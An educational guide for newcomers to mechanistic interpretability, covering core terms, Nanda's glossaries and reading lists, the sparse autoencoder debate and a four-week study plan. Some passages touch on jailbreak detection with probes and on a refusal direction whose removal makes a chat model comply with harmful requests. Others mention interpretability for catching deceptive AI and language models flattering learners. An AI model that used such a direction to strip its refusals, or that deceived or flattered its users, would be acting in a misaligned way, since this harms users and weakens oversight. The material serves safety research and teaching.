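# Glossaries, reading lists and survey papers for newcomers to mechanistic interpretability

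## What mechanistic interpretability is and what newcomers are given to read

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network computes its outputs by examining the values that arise inside the network and the numbers it learned in training. Neural networks underlie chatbots, image classifiers and most other current AI. Their developers write the training procedure, but they don't choose the millions or billions of numbers that training produces. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda compares mechanistic interpretability to turning a compiled program, the unreadable file that a computer runs, back into source code that a programmer can follow.

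The comparison holds only if there is something readable to recover. Nanda (2024), in the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, called this the core hypothesis of the field. Under this hypothesis, models learn algorithms that people can understand because such structure helps them predict text, but training does not push them to make it legible. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) leave more room for doubt. Their survey of about 180 pages, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, cites work suggesting that some meaningful computations may have no faithful description in human language.

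Most testing of AI systems examines behaviour, by asking the system questions and grading its answers. Barez and colleagues point out that two networks with identical answers can run very different computations, one sound and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar questions. Grades alone do not distinguish the two. Looking inside the networks might, though it takes far more computing and researcher time. Some authors use "mechanistic" only for work that establishes causes inside the network, while others apply it to any inspection of the internals.

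### Inside a network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Suppose one step multiplies its first input by 2 and its second by −1, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. Inputs of 3 and 1 give 5, while inputs of 1 and 4 give 0 because their total is −2. The multipliers are called weights, and training adjusts them. Replacing negative totals with zero is a nonlinear function called ReLU. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer.

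An activation is a value, or a list of values, that the network computes on the way from input to output, like the 5 above. Activations change from one input to the next, while weights stay the same. A neuron is one coordinate of a hidden layer (a layer between input and output), taken after the nonlinear function, so a hidden layer that outputs five numbers has five neurons. Some neurons respond to a recognisable pattern. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in an early layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each responding most strongly to a different orientation.

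A layer's activations also form a vector, and much of the field's vocabulary depends on treating them as one. Olah and colleagues define a direction as a linear combination of neurons in a layer. For example, if a layer has two neurons with activations 3 and 4, the activations point along the direction (0.6, 0.8) with a strength of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The direction (1, 0) gives the first neuron's activation alone, so a neuron is a special case of a direction.

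The transformer is the network design behind modern language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. One of Nanda's examples is a sentence about two shoppers, John and Mary, that stops just before naming the person John gives some milk to. A good model continues it with "Mary", which requires moving information about the names to the end of the sentence. Attention heads move information between positions. The other main components, multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, process each position separately and contain the transformer's neurons.

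Heads and MLP layers communicate through the residual stream, a running sum of vectors that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez and colleagues write it as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention heads have added their output. If the stream enters as (1, 0), the heads add (0, 2) and the MLP layer adds (1, −1), it leaves as (2, 1). Because the result is a sum, a researcher can separate it into what each component added.

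The difference between an MLP's hidden layer and the residual stream confuses beginners. In the hidden layer, the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which gives individual neurons meaning. No such function acts on the residual stream's coordinates, so there is no particular reason for any single coordinate to mean something, and researchers look for directions instead. Nanda adds that the usual training method and the computer's number format slightly favour the coordinate axes, so the distinction is one of degree.

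### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is, roughly, something that a network represents internally. Nanda's examples include "this text is Python code" and "this token is the final token in the phrase 'Eiffel Tower'". A circuit is, roughly, the part of a network that carries out one piece of computation. Olah and colleagues traced how a neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars from windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The weights that connect the window and wheel detectors to the car detector are part of a circuit.

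Researchers test such an explanation by intervening in the network. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or some neutral value, so that researchers can see what changes. Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, such as the sentence about John and Mary and the same sentence with other names, copies one activation from the second run into the first, and checks whether the predicted name changes.

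Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features, and this makes a network harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether a shared look explained this, they generated images that excite the neuron as much as possible, and got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts with no common look. Connections between polysemantic neurons are also hard to interpret, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections, too many to consider individually.

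The same article offers an explanation. After the layer with the clean car detector, InceptionV1 no longer has a car neuron and spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition, and the word now means representing more features than there are dimensions, so that features interfere with one another. Superposition can be useful because most features are absent most of the time. Nanda, summarising later work at the AI company Anthropic, gives a small example. One number $h$ holds two features, with $h = x_1 - x_2$, and later layers read the first feature from the positive part of $h$ and the second from the negative part. When only one feature is present, the reading is exact. When both are present at full strength, they cancel and the network detects neither. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, exactly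 one is present in nearly 2% of inputs and both are present in 0.01%.

Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. For example, two features in a layer of two neurons could lie along the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). These directions are at right angles, so the features do not interfere, yet each neuron helps represent both. Barez and colleagues therefore still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. They cite a result by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

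Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, are an attempt to pull the features apart again. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

Each $\phi_i$ is a direction the SAE has learned, and nearly all the strengths $\alpha_i$ are zero for any given input. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises the use of many entries. A dictionary entry is called a latent, though many authors say "feature", which can lead readers to confuse what the SAE produced with what the network uses. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have extracted millions of entries this way, many of them easier to interpret than single neurons. They also warn that many may play no causal role in the model, and that the method can find interpretable entries even where there is no superposition.

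These working definitions are good enough to start reading with. Sources differ on whether a feature is a property of the input or an object inside the network. They also differ on what a circuit can consist of and which test it has to pass to count as one.

### Why newcomers needed introductions

This vocabulary came into use faster than anyone explained it. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the term, report that until mid-2023 most research under this name appeared on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Formal publication was rare, and some people in the AI safety community argued against it because they thought it would speed up the development of dangerous systems. As a result, many academics who had studied language models for years with similar methods did not know that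 the newer community existed.

Newcomers had trouble finding definitions of the field's terms. *Zoom In* had a glossary of 13 entries, but it left out "superposition", which was explained only in a passage about cars and dogs. In December 2022 Nanda complained that the jargon was "scattered across various papers", most of them well written but none meant as an introduction to the field. Nanda had worked at Anthropic with Chris Olah, the main author of *Zoom In*, and by early 2023, when Filan (2023) interviewed Nanda for a podcast, was doing independent research and producing resources to help build the field. Bereska and Gavves (2024) found that the most accessible introductions were also scattered, across blog posts and lists, and gave this as a reason for writing their survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*.

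Nanda and the two survey authors all call the problem research debt. The term comes from *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), an essay published three years before Olah's *Zoom In*. Olah and Carter compare a research field to a mountain that every newcomer has to climb, and argue that much of the climb is unnecessary because earlier researchers left their ideas half explained. They adapt the programming term "technical debt", which refers to quick work now that makes trouble later, and use "research debt" for the burden that builds up when nobody does the work of explaining.

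They argue that an author explains an idea once, but every reader has to work to understand it. If each of $N$ researchers writes up one idea and studies everyone else's, each spends effort on the order of $a + bN$, where $a$ is the effort of explaining an idea and $b$ the effort of understanding one other person's. When a group grows from 10 people to 100, each member still writes one explanation but has to read 99 instead of 9. At some size people give up on following everyone and retreat into specialties, and the field fragments. Putting more effort into explaining, which raises $a$, lowers $b$ for every reader. In their example, saving one second for each of 100,000 readers of a blog post saves nearly 30 hours in total.

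Olah and Carter argue for this but measure neither quantity. Their argument does fit what happened in mechanistic interpretability, where two communities worked on similar questions without reading each other's work. They also write that bad exposition is only part of the debt and that the rest consists of ideas nobody has fully digested. A glossary therefore can't clear all of it. It can gather definitions that already exist, but when Nanda calls "circuit" a "fairly fuzzy and poorly defined term", the problem is in the idea, and better wording will not remove it.

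### Four kinds of document

A newcomer who meets the word "superposition" in a paper can look it up in an explainer with a glossary. Nanda's explainer defines the term, distinguishes it from polysemanticity and explains why the difference matters. It is meant both as a reference to consult while reading papers and as an overview of the field to read from the beginning.

The definition there uses the terms "dimension" and "basis", so a reader who has never studied linear algebra needs a prerequisite guide to find out what to learn first. *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, by Nanda and Smith, lists a limited amount of mathematics, programming and machine learning, along with a thorough grasp of the transformer. They wrote it partly to reassure newcomers, since they think people wildly overestimate the skills they need.

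A reading list sets out which papers to read and in what order. Nanda's *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers* also marks which parts of a paper deserve close reading and which the reader can skim or skip. As the title indicates, the selection reflects one researcher's taste. Such a list helps only readers who can already follow the papers.

A survey is a paper that reviews and organises other researchers' findings. Someone who wants to know whether superposition happens in large language models needs a survey such as the one by Barez and colleagues, which sets out the evidence for the superposition hypothesis and the reasons for caution, with references for both.

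Real documents combine these jobs. The survey by Barez and colleagues has a section defining the basic concepts, and *Zoom In* is a research article with a glossary at the end. Material for newcomers also goes out of date at different rates. Nanda's list now opens with a notice directing readers to a second version. The prerequisite guide also points to a better starting place, but its advice on linear algebra is as good as ever.

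### Timeline

Saphra and Wiegreffe supply the dates for the two series of articles with "Circuits" in their names.

- 10 March 2020: Olah and colleagues, *Zoom In*, the first article in the series by Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020), *Thread: Circuits*, in the online journal Distill
- April 2021: end of the Distill series
- 2021: Elhage and colleagues, in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits series
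- 2022: Elhage and colleagues, *Toy Models of Superposition*
- December 2022: Nanda, explainer and glossary
- 2024: Bereska and Gavves, survey
- 2024: Ferrando and colleagues, technical primer
- July 2024: Rai, Zhou and colleagues, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*
- Late 2024: Saphra and Wiegreffe, *Mechanistic?*
- January 2025: Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*
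- 2026: Barez and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*

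## Deciding what to learn first and which papers to read

Mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast. Newcomers can't read everything these researchers publish, so they have to choose which papers to skip. They also have to decide how much mathematics and programming to learn before starting on the papers. Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, wrote or co-wrote three guides to getting started and two annotated reading lists. The advice in these guides and lists differs in places because the field changed between publications.

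### Three guides to getting started

The *Barebones Guide* by Nanda and Smith is a list of skills. Nanda's *Concrete Steps to Get Started* arranges skills like these into steps and gives several of them a test learners can apply on their own. *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, from September 2025, covers the whole route to a research job and sets a deadline for the preparation.

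All three assume familiarity with some programming tools. NumPy is a Python library for arrays of numbers, and PyTorch is a Python library for neural networks. TransformerLens is a library for running language models and reading or changing their activations. GPT-2 is an OpenAI language model from 2019, and its smallest version runs in a free online notebook. The 2025 guide also covers linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, and maximally activating examples, which are the texts that activate a given neuron or latent most strongly.

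| | Nanda and Smith | *Concrete Steps* | 2025 guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Linear algebra, basic probability, gradients and the chain rule | Whatever the reader lacks from the Barebones guide | Linear algebra above all, then basic probability, information theory, optimisation and vector calculus |
| Coding | Python, NumPy, PyTorch | PyTorch, TransformerLens, a plotting library | PyTorch, one interpretability library, calling a language model from code |
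| Concepts | The transformer, in depth | The transformer, and optionally the contents of Nanda's explainer | The transformer, activation patching, linear probes, using SAEs, maximally activating examples |
| Time | No limit | No limit, but at least a third of it on code | At most one month, or about 200 working hours |
| Test of being ready | Write and train a tiny GPT-2 | Train a network to read handwritten digits, understand 80% of a tutorial's solutions, have a rough intuition for 80% of the explainer's sections | Code each of the four techniques on GPT-2 Small and explain it correctly |

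Linear algebra comes first because researchers describe activations as vectors and debate which axes to measure them on. Nanda and Smith want readers to understand a change of basis, which is a change of axes. For example, neuron activations of (3, 4) become (5, 0) when measured along the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), since the second direction gives 3 × (−0.8) + 4 × 0.6 = 0. The network hasn't changed, but the same activity is now described by one active direction instead of two active neurons. A reader who finds this obvious can follow most arguments about whether to study neurons or directions.

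Nanda and Smith treat singular value decomposition as a bonus topic. It splits what a matrix does into separate stretches along perpendicular directions. But by 2025 Nanda wanted learners to make sure they understood it, along with the difference between low-rank and full-rank matrices. The output of a low-rank matrix doesn't depend on most directions of its input. The matrices inside an attention head are low-rank, so each head reads only a small part of the residual stream. Nanda advises against learning other areas of mathematics except for fun.

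The tests of readiness measure different things. For a glossary, Nanda deliberately asks only for a rough intuition for 80% of the sections, which a learner can get by reading alone. They should know what a section is about, why it might matter and when to come back to it. Building a GPT-2 takes working knowledge of every part. Nanda and Smith call this hard, and think anyone who manages it basically understands the architecture. The 2025 guide lets learners look things up and get help from a language model while coding, because Nanda cares most about whether they can explain the core of each technique.

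The deadline is the largest change. *Concrete Steps* lets learners move on once they pass the tests, however long that takes. In 2025 Nanda told learners to move on after a month even if they don't feel finished, since they may never feel finished. Under this plan, they then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, then work in sprints of one or two weeks.

### Reading first or experimenting first

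The deadline reflects a dispute about whether to read or write code first. Nanda thinks academics in particular make the mistake of reading papers for months before they write any code. Experiments on small models take minutes, so learners quickly find out when an idea is wrong. Working on a project also shows them which gaps in their knowledge matter, which is hard to tell from a list of papers. *Do we need sparsity afterall* is an example of an early project. An applicant to Nanda's mentoring programme spent about 20 hours over eight days on it, comparing neuron activations across prompts in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. The applicant looked only at the neurons with the most effect on the output and often found interpretable patterns. It is uncertain whether the patterns hold beyond those settings, but well-funded teams were working on the same question.

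Nanda gives several good reasons to read first. People who don't know the literature repeat finished work, or join a line of research that its founders have already left. They also miss simple explanations. Nanda says the most common mistake junior researchers make is building an elaborate account of a behaviour that has a simple cause, and recommends learning what the tiniest transformers can do so as to rule out simple causes first. Researchers also need to know what others have tried in order to choose strong baselines, the simpler methods that a new one has to beat. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results kept misleading a team that tested sparse autoencoders, and how the improvements disappeared each time the team found a strong baseline.

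Experiments are also a poor way to decide whether the research is worth doing. UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026), a graduate reading group, spent the first four of its fifteen weeks on what interpretability is for before turning to methods. When a reader asked how long to spend choosing a research area, Nanda answered that a weekend project is the best way to find out whether the work suits someone. Nanda conceded that trying things is less useful for judging whether the work will make AI safer, and that reading the key recent papers helps more.

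Neither side compares learners who took the two routes. Nanda's view comes from experience supervising newcomers, though they were selected for wanting to do research. Most of the disagreement goes away once the purpose of a project is clear. A project needs a literature review only if it claims something new, because it doesn't matter if a throwaway project repeats earlier work. Nanda's stages follow this distinction, with novelty starting to matter only in the sprints. He recommends spending little effort on most papers and a great deal on a few, with at least one read in full during the first month and summarised in writing.

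### Learning with a language model

The 2025 guide relies heavily on language models as tutors. The learner puts a survey into the model's context window, the text the model can draw on while it answers. Nanda suggests the technical primer by Ferrando and colleagues, which is too long for a beginner to read in full. The learner then explains a technique such as activation patching, asks the model what is wrong with the explanation, and revises it until the model finds no more mistakes. Nanda also recommends loading *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) and having the model write exercises on it.

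With the survey in the model's context window, the model can work from definitions that the learner can check, rather than from whatever it retained from training. But the survey can also make the answers out of date. A model given a 2024 primer is likely to describe sparse autoencoders as the field saw them in 2024, unless the learner adds something newer.

A larger risk is that language models tend to approve of what users show them, so a learner who asks whether a wrong explanation is right may be told that it is. Nanda suggests presenting the explanation as someone else's work, such as that of a friend who has asked for brutal honesty, so that the agreeable response is to point out faults. But a model told to be harsh may also criticize a correct explanation, so the learner still has to check each objection against the survey.

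Nanda also suggests putting a question to several models, reasoning that a point found in two separate answers probably isn't made up. This is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked separately, because the models learned from much the same text and can make the same mistake. It is safer to ask for quotations that support the answer and look them up, as Nanda also suggests. For coding exercises, Nanda recommends using the model only as a tutor and not copying code. Nanda expected this part of the guide to become outdated quickly, and newer models have replaced the ones it recommends, but the method does not depend on a particular model.

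### Annotated lists, collections and syllabuses

In the 2022 list, Nanda sorts papers into four groups by priority, starting with papers that explain what the field is and ending with extras. For *Toy Models of Superposition*, Nanda recommends the basic intuitions and the first two sections, and says readers can skim the rest. For a paper on induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, Nanda suggests focusing on the key concepts and two of the arguments, and skimming or skipping "all the rigour".

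Nanda's July 2024 list groups papers by subject and marks the most important in bold. Nanda advises reading all the summaries first and then choosing a few papers, and thinks the summaries may be about as good as skimming the papers themselves. One section covers papers that were later found to have flaws. In 2022 Nanda had called the paper on ROME, a method for editing facts in a language model, a strong contender for favourite paper by anyone except Chris Olah. The paper describes a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Follow-up work suggested that the edit had not changed the old fact, but had added a new one strong enough to override it. If a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, an edited model could answer "Rome". In the 2024 list Nanda wrote the explanation of the flaw in a simple letter cipher so that readers could look for the flaw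 first.

Nanda says the 2024 list favours recent work and Nanda's own, and does not try to credit whoever had an idea first. In its section on sparse autoencoders, four of the eight papers come from Nanda's team or from people Nanda mentored. A paper can also rank low because Nanda has not read it closely. The 2022 list puts a survey of academic interpretability research in its last group, and Nanda admitted in the comments to having only "vaguely skimmed" the survey. The lists are an experienced colleague's opinion, which is very useful to someone with a month to spend, but a paper's omission is weak evidence that it is bad.

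Collected lists, many of them on the code-sharing site GitHub, are meant to be comprehensive. *Field Guide*, a website hosted there and updated in February 2026, is meant to cover the whole field, including its people, tools and open problems as well as papers. Such a collection is useful for checking whether work on a subject exists, but less useful for deciding what to skip, because each addition makes it longer. *notes on interpretability*, a personal collection, has a more helpful design because it sorts papers by the kind of insight they are meant to provide, so a reader can start from a question.

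UC Berkeley's reading group had to fit its list into fifteen weeks, with one or two main readings for most of them. Seven weeks covered ways of intervening on a model or finding meaningful directions in its activations, from activation patching to causal tests of explanations. Sparse autoencoders got one week. The list also includes two papers on how language models relate to the brain, a subject missing from Nanda's lists, and ends with readings on deceptive AI systems and on models that produce misleading explanations of other models.

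*Week 6*, from MAIA, an AI safety student group at MIT, covers both interpretability and the evaluation of AI systems in a single week. It sorts readings into core, recommended and further, and puts the best-known papers on superposition and sparse autoencoders under further. Its goals also differ from Nanda's tests. By the end of the week, students should be able to give the strongest case for and against relying on interpretability to detect deceptive AI, which isn't necessary for coding activation patching. Nanda's lists are better for future researchers, while a syllabus is better for people who have to judge the field's claims.

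### How a list ages: sparse autoencoders

The 2022 list originally had nothing on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Nanda later marked *Towards Monosemanticity* for addition to the top group. In this 2023 paper, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used an SAE to extract interpretable features from a one-layer language model. In his July 2024 list, Nanda called SAEs one of the most promising tools in the field, but warned that his advice might look substantially different within a year or two. As a test, he proposed that SAEs should beat existing methods in a fair comparison on at least some real tasks if they are as useful as researchers think.

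Nanda's own team ran such a test. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in results published in March 2025, tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot from its activations. The standard method is a linear probe, which computes one weighted sum of the activation $h$ and flags the request if the result is above zero:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

An SAE rewrites $h$ as $\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i + e$, where $e$ is the part it fails to reconstruct. The same score is then

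$$s = \sum_i \alpha_i (w \cdot \phi_i) + w \cdot e + b$$

An SAE probe uses only a few of the strengths $\alpha_i$ and learns a weight for each. The team hoped this would make it more reliable on unfamiliar requests, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents has less opportunity than a linear probe to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. The test set included jailbreaks, prompts worded to get a model to comply with harmful requests, which the training data did not contain. The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A probe on a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents could, and they also worked on new examples of the familiar kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data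 closed only about half the gap. A linear probe given the SAE's full reconstruction also fell short on unfamiliar examples, which suggests that some of the useful information was in $e$.

The result has more than one explanation. Smith and colleagues point out that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. If so, the SAE could be working as intended while the linear probe draws on a mixture of many concepts. A critic made a related objection, that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they use few concepts, not SAEs in particular. Either way, the SAE did worse than the probe at a task people wanted it to do. But its latents did help the team find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training data, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and remove them before the comparison.

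In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes on many datasets and under several conditions. On average, the probes did worse than ordinary linear classifiers in every condition. They sometimes did better on single datasets, but adding them to a collection of other methods brought no consistent gain. SAEs had looked useful for spotting bad data, but simple methods did about as well.

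Another test, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), used artificial data built from known features. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore reconstruct data well without finding the true features. This matters because many earlier papers, including some on the 2024 list, measured progress largely by how well an SAE reconstructs activations with few latents.

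By September 2025, Nanda described the field as being at the tail end of a fad for incremental SAE research. The guide defines a fad as a subject that many people work on for a year or so, until they find its limits and the field moves on. Nanda criticizes small changes to SAE design and papers that apply an SAE to something just to see what happens, but still recommends SAEs as one tool among several, especially when researchers don't know what they are looking for. Using an SAE is still one of the guide's four essential techniques, though learners no longer need to train one. Nanda also calls two older subjects fads, one of which includes Nanda's own early work.

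The change extended beyond SAEs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the Google DeepMind team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could solve directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to aim at decomposing models completely into interpretable parts, and now prefers work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the output can miss more.

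Meanwhile, researchers challenged the original reason for building SAEs, which was that single neurons seemed too tangled to study. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs do. Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In*, goes much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and now thinks the earlier paper's famous example of superposition, a car feature spread over dog neurons, was a misreading. *Zoom In* assumed that later layers recovered the car from that combination, but Cammarata reports that nothing in the network does so. From early checks of a language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. This rough figure depends on how many weak activations are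 included.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) support this view with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a larger open model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Another model, given a written description of a neuron, could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. However, they compared against random text, which is easier to tell apart than text on a similar subject. They also found some neurons that really are polysemantic.

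Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a reason why neurons may have looked less interpretable than they are. Earlier researchers mostly studied what makes a neuron fire, while Shone and Dunlap also studied what it adds to the output. For example, one neuron responds both to a password-cracking tool and to a question about a Gospel. These seem unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

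Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which fits what Smith and colleagues found for SAEs. A linear probe is still a better starting point for someone who can label what they want to detect. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the new work on neurons but cautions that nobody outside the big companies can tell whether it applies to models with unpublished designs.

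There is still a case for continuing with SAEs. The strongest recent evidence comes from matching mathematical statements in one computer proof language to their counterparts in another. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares statements by their SAE latents and gives rare latents more weight, as a search engine does with rare words. In tests on two pairs of languages, this beat every other method at every layer and dictionary size tested. Without the weighting, latents did worse than ordinary activations in 15 of 18 comparisons. A random dictionary with the same weighting did worse than the SAE on every task, so the SAE had learned something useful that was harder to get from the raw activations.

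Smith and colleagues add that it is very hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. They find Matryoshka SAEs encouraging because a fairly small change to the training objective seemed to reduce two known problems. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still called SAEs a valuable tool and presented a new variety.

For a newcomer in December 2026, this means learning to use an SAE that someone else has trained, which takes a few days at most, and comparing it with a linear probe and with plain neurons on any task that matters. SAEs are a poor choice of first research subject unless the project addresses a known flaw. The 2024 list still explains well how SAEs work, but its ranking of them is out of date, as Nanda has said in a later review of the list.

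### A four-week plan for December 2026

Two newer methods belong in any current plan. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so they checked their case studies with other methods.

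The other is the Jacobian lens, a successor to the logit lens. A model's final step turns the residual stream into a prediction of the next token, and the logit lens applies that step to an earlier layer. This tends to work only near the end of the network. The Jacobian lens uses derivatives, averaged over many positions in text, to read out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations, fitting each group separately and largely discarding the groups that gave poor readings.

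These entries from the 2024 list are the ones to replace:

| Entry in the 2024 list | What to read now | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Gated SAEs* and *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* | Smith and colleagues, then Kantamneni and colleagues | Whether SAEs beat simpler tools matters more than gains in reconstruction |
| *Towards Monosemanticity*, in full | Its account of the method, then Tigges and colleagues | It studied a one-layer model, and newer work finds neurons in large models much easier to interpret |
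| *Indirect Object Identification* | *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) | By 2025 Nanda thought that finding a circuit was no longer enough for new research |
| *Logit Lens* | Its main idea, then Ayonrinde and Lindsey | The logit lens misses most of what happens in early and middle layers |
| *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | The older method worked poorly, and the newer one describes whole activations |

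Other entries have held up. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* was near the top of both of Nanda's lists, and the transformer's basic structure has not changed enough to make it outdated. *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching* and *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* are on both the 2024 list and Berkeley's syllabus two years later, though different people chose them for different readers. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, an older paper, has become more useful now that researchers are returning to neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues took the texts that most strongly activated one coordinate of a model's residual stream. The texts from each dataset had a clear common theme, but the theme differed between datasets. The coordinate was not an MLP neuron, but researchers could be misled in the same way by any unit they label from its top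 examples.

The plan below takes 40 hours a week and assumes basic Python and some machine learning. The estimated hours total 160, including 101 for code, which leaves 40 of Nanda's 200 hours for learning any missing prerequisites.

| Week | Reading and study | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linear algebra (8 hours); the parts of *A Mathematical Framework* that Nanda marks for close reading (8) | Write and train a small GPT-2 (24) |
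| 2 | *Toy Models of Superposition*, first two sections (3); introduction to the BERT paper (1); Cammarata and the first part by Shone and Dunlap (4); *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching* (4) | Tutorials on reading and patching activations (28) |
| 3 | Smith and colleagues (3); *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (6); Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (4); Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2) | Detect one property of a text with a linear probe, SAE latents and single neurons, and compare the results (25) |
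| 4 | The refusal paper in full, with a written summary (12); Lindsey and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (4) | Repeat the refusal result on a newer open model (24) |

In week 2, *Toy Models of Superposition* comes before Cammarata's essay because it gives the standard account of why neurons are hard to interpret, and the essay makes little sense to someone who doesn't know that account. For the week 3 exercise, the learner can look up neurons on Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026), whose parent site added pages for 8.6 million neurons from nine models in November 2026.

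Week 4 uses the refusal paper because its result is easy to test. Arditi and colleagues found one direction that makes a chat model refuse harmless requests when added and comply with harmful ones when removed. Nanda suggests the paper as a first project, partly because a learner can reuse its data on a new model. At 24 hours, it also fits the one to five days Nanda allows for a throwaway project.

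A reader with ten hours a week would need sixteen weeks for all this, and Nanda lets part-time learners take longer than a month. At that pace, the reader would benefit from checking for newer work before starting the week 3 readings, most of which were less than two years old in December 2026.

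## Looking a term up in a glossary

Learners who start reading papers early soon meet terms no course has taught them. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, from December 2022, was meant to be the standard place to look them up. It has somewhat more than 30,000 words, the length of a short book. Most people will open it for a single term, so it helps to know how Nanda organised it and which entries need care.

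### What is in Nanda's glossary

The glossary groups its entries by subject, not alphabetically. The first section covers mechanistic interpretability, including features, directions and superposition. The next sections cover general machine learning, the parts of a transformer, findings about language models, and research techniques, and the last part lists software and models.

The order of the entries matters to a newcomer who reads from the top for an overview of the field, the other use Nanda had in mind, but not to someone searching for a word from a paper. The newcomer meets "privileged basis" before the entry that defines a basis, and keys, queries and the residual stream long before the entries that explain them. Anyone who doesn't know how a transformer works would do better to read the machine learning and transformer parts first.

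The entry on ablation is typical. Nanda briefly defines the term, then explains that deleting an activation can mean several things. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average, and random ablation copies in its value from another input. Nanda gives small examples of what can go wrong. If an activation always lies between 100 and 102, later layers may rely on it as a constant, and setting it to zero may break the model. If the activations always lie on a circle, their average is the centre, a value the model never produces. Nanda also warns about dropout, a training method that sets random activations to zero. Models trained with it learn to work with missing parts, so an important component can look unimportant when ablated.

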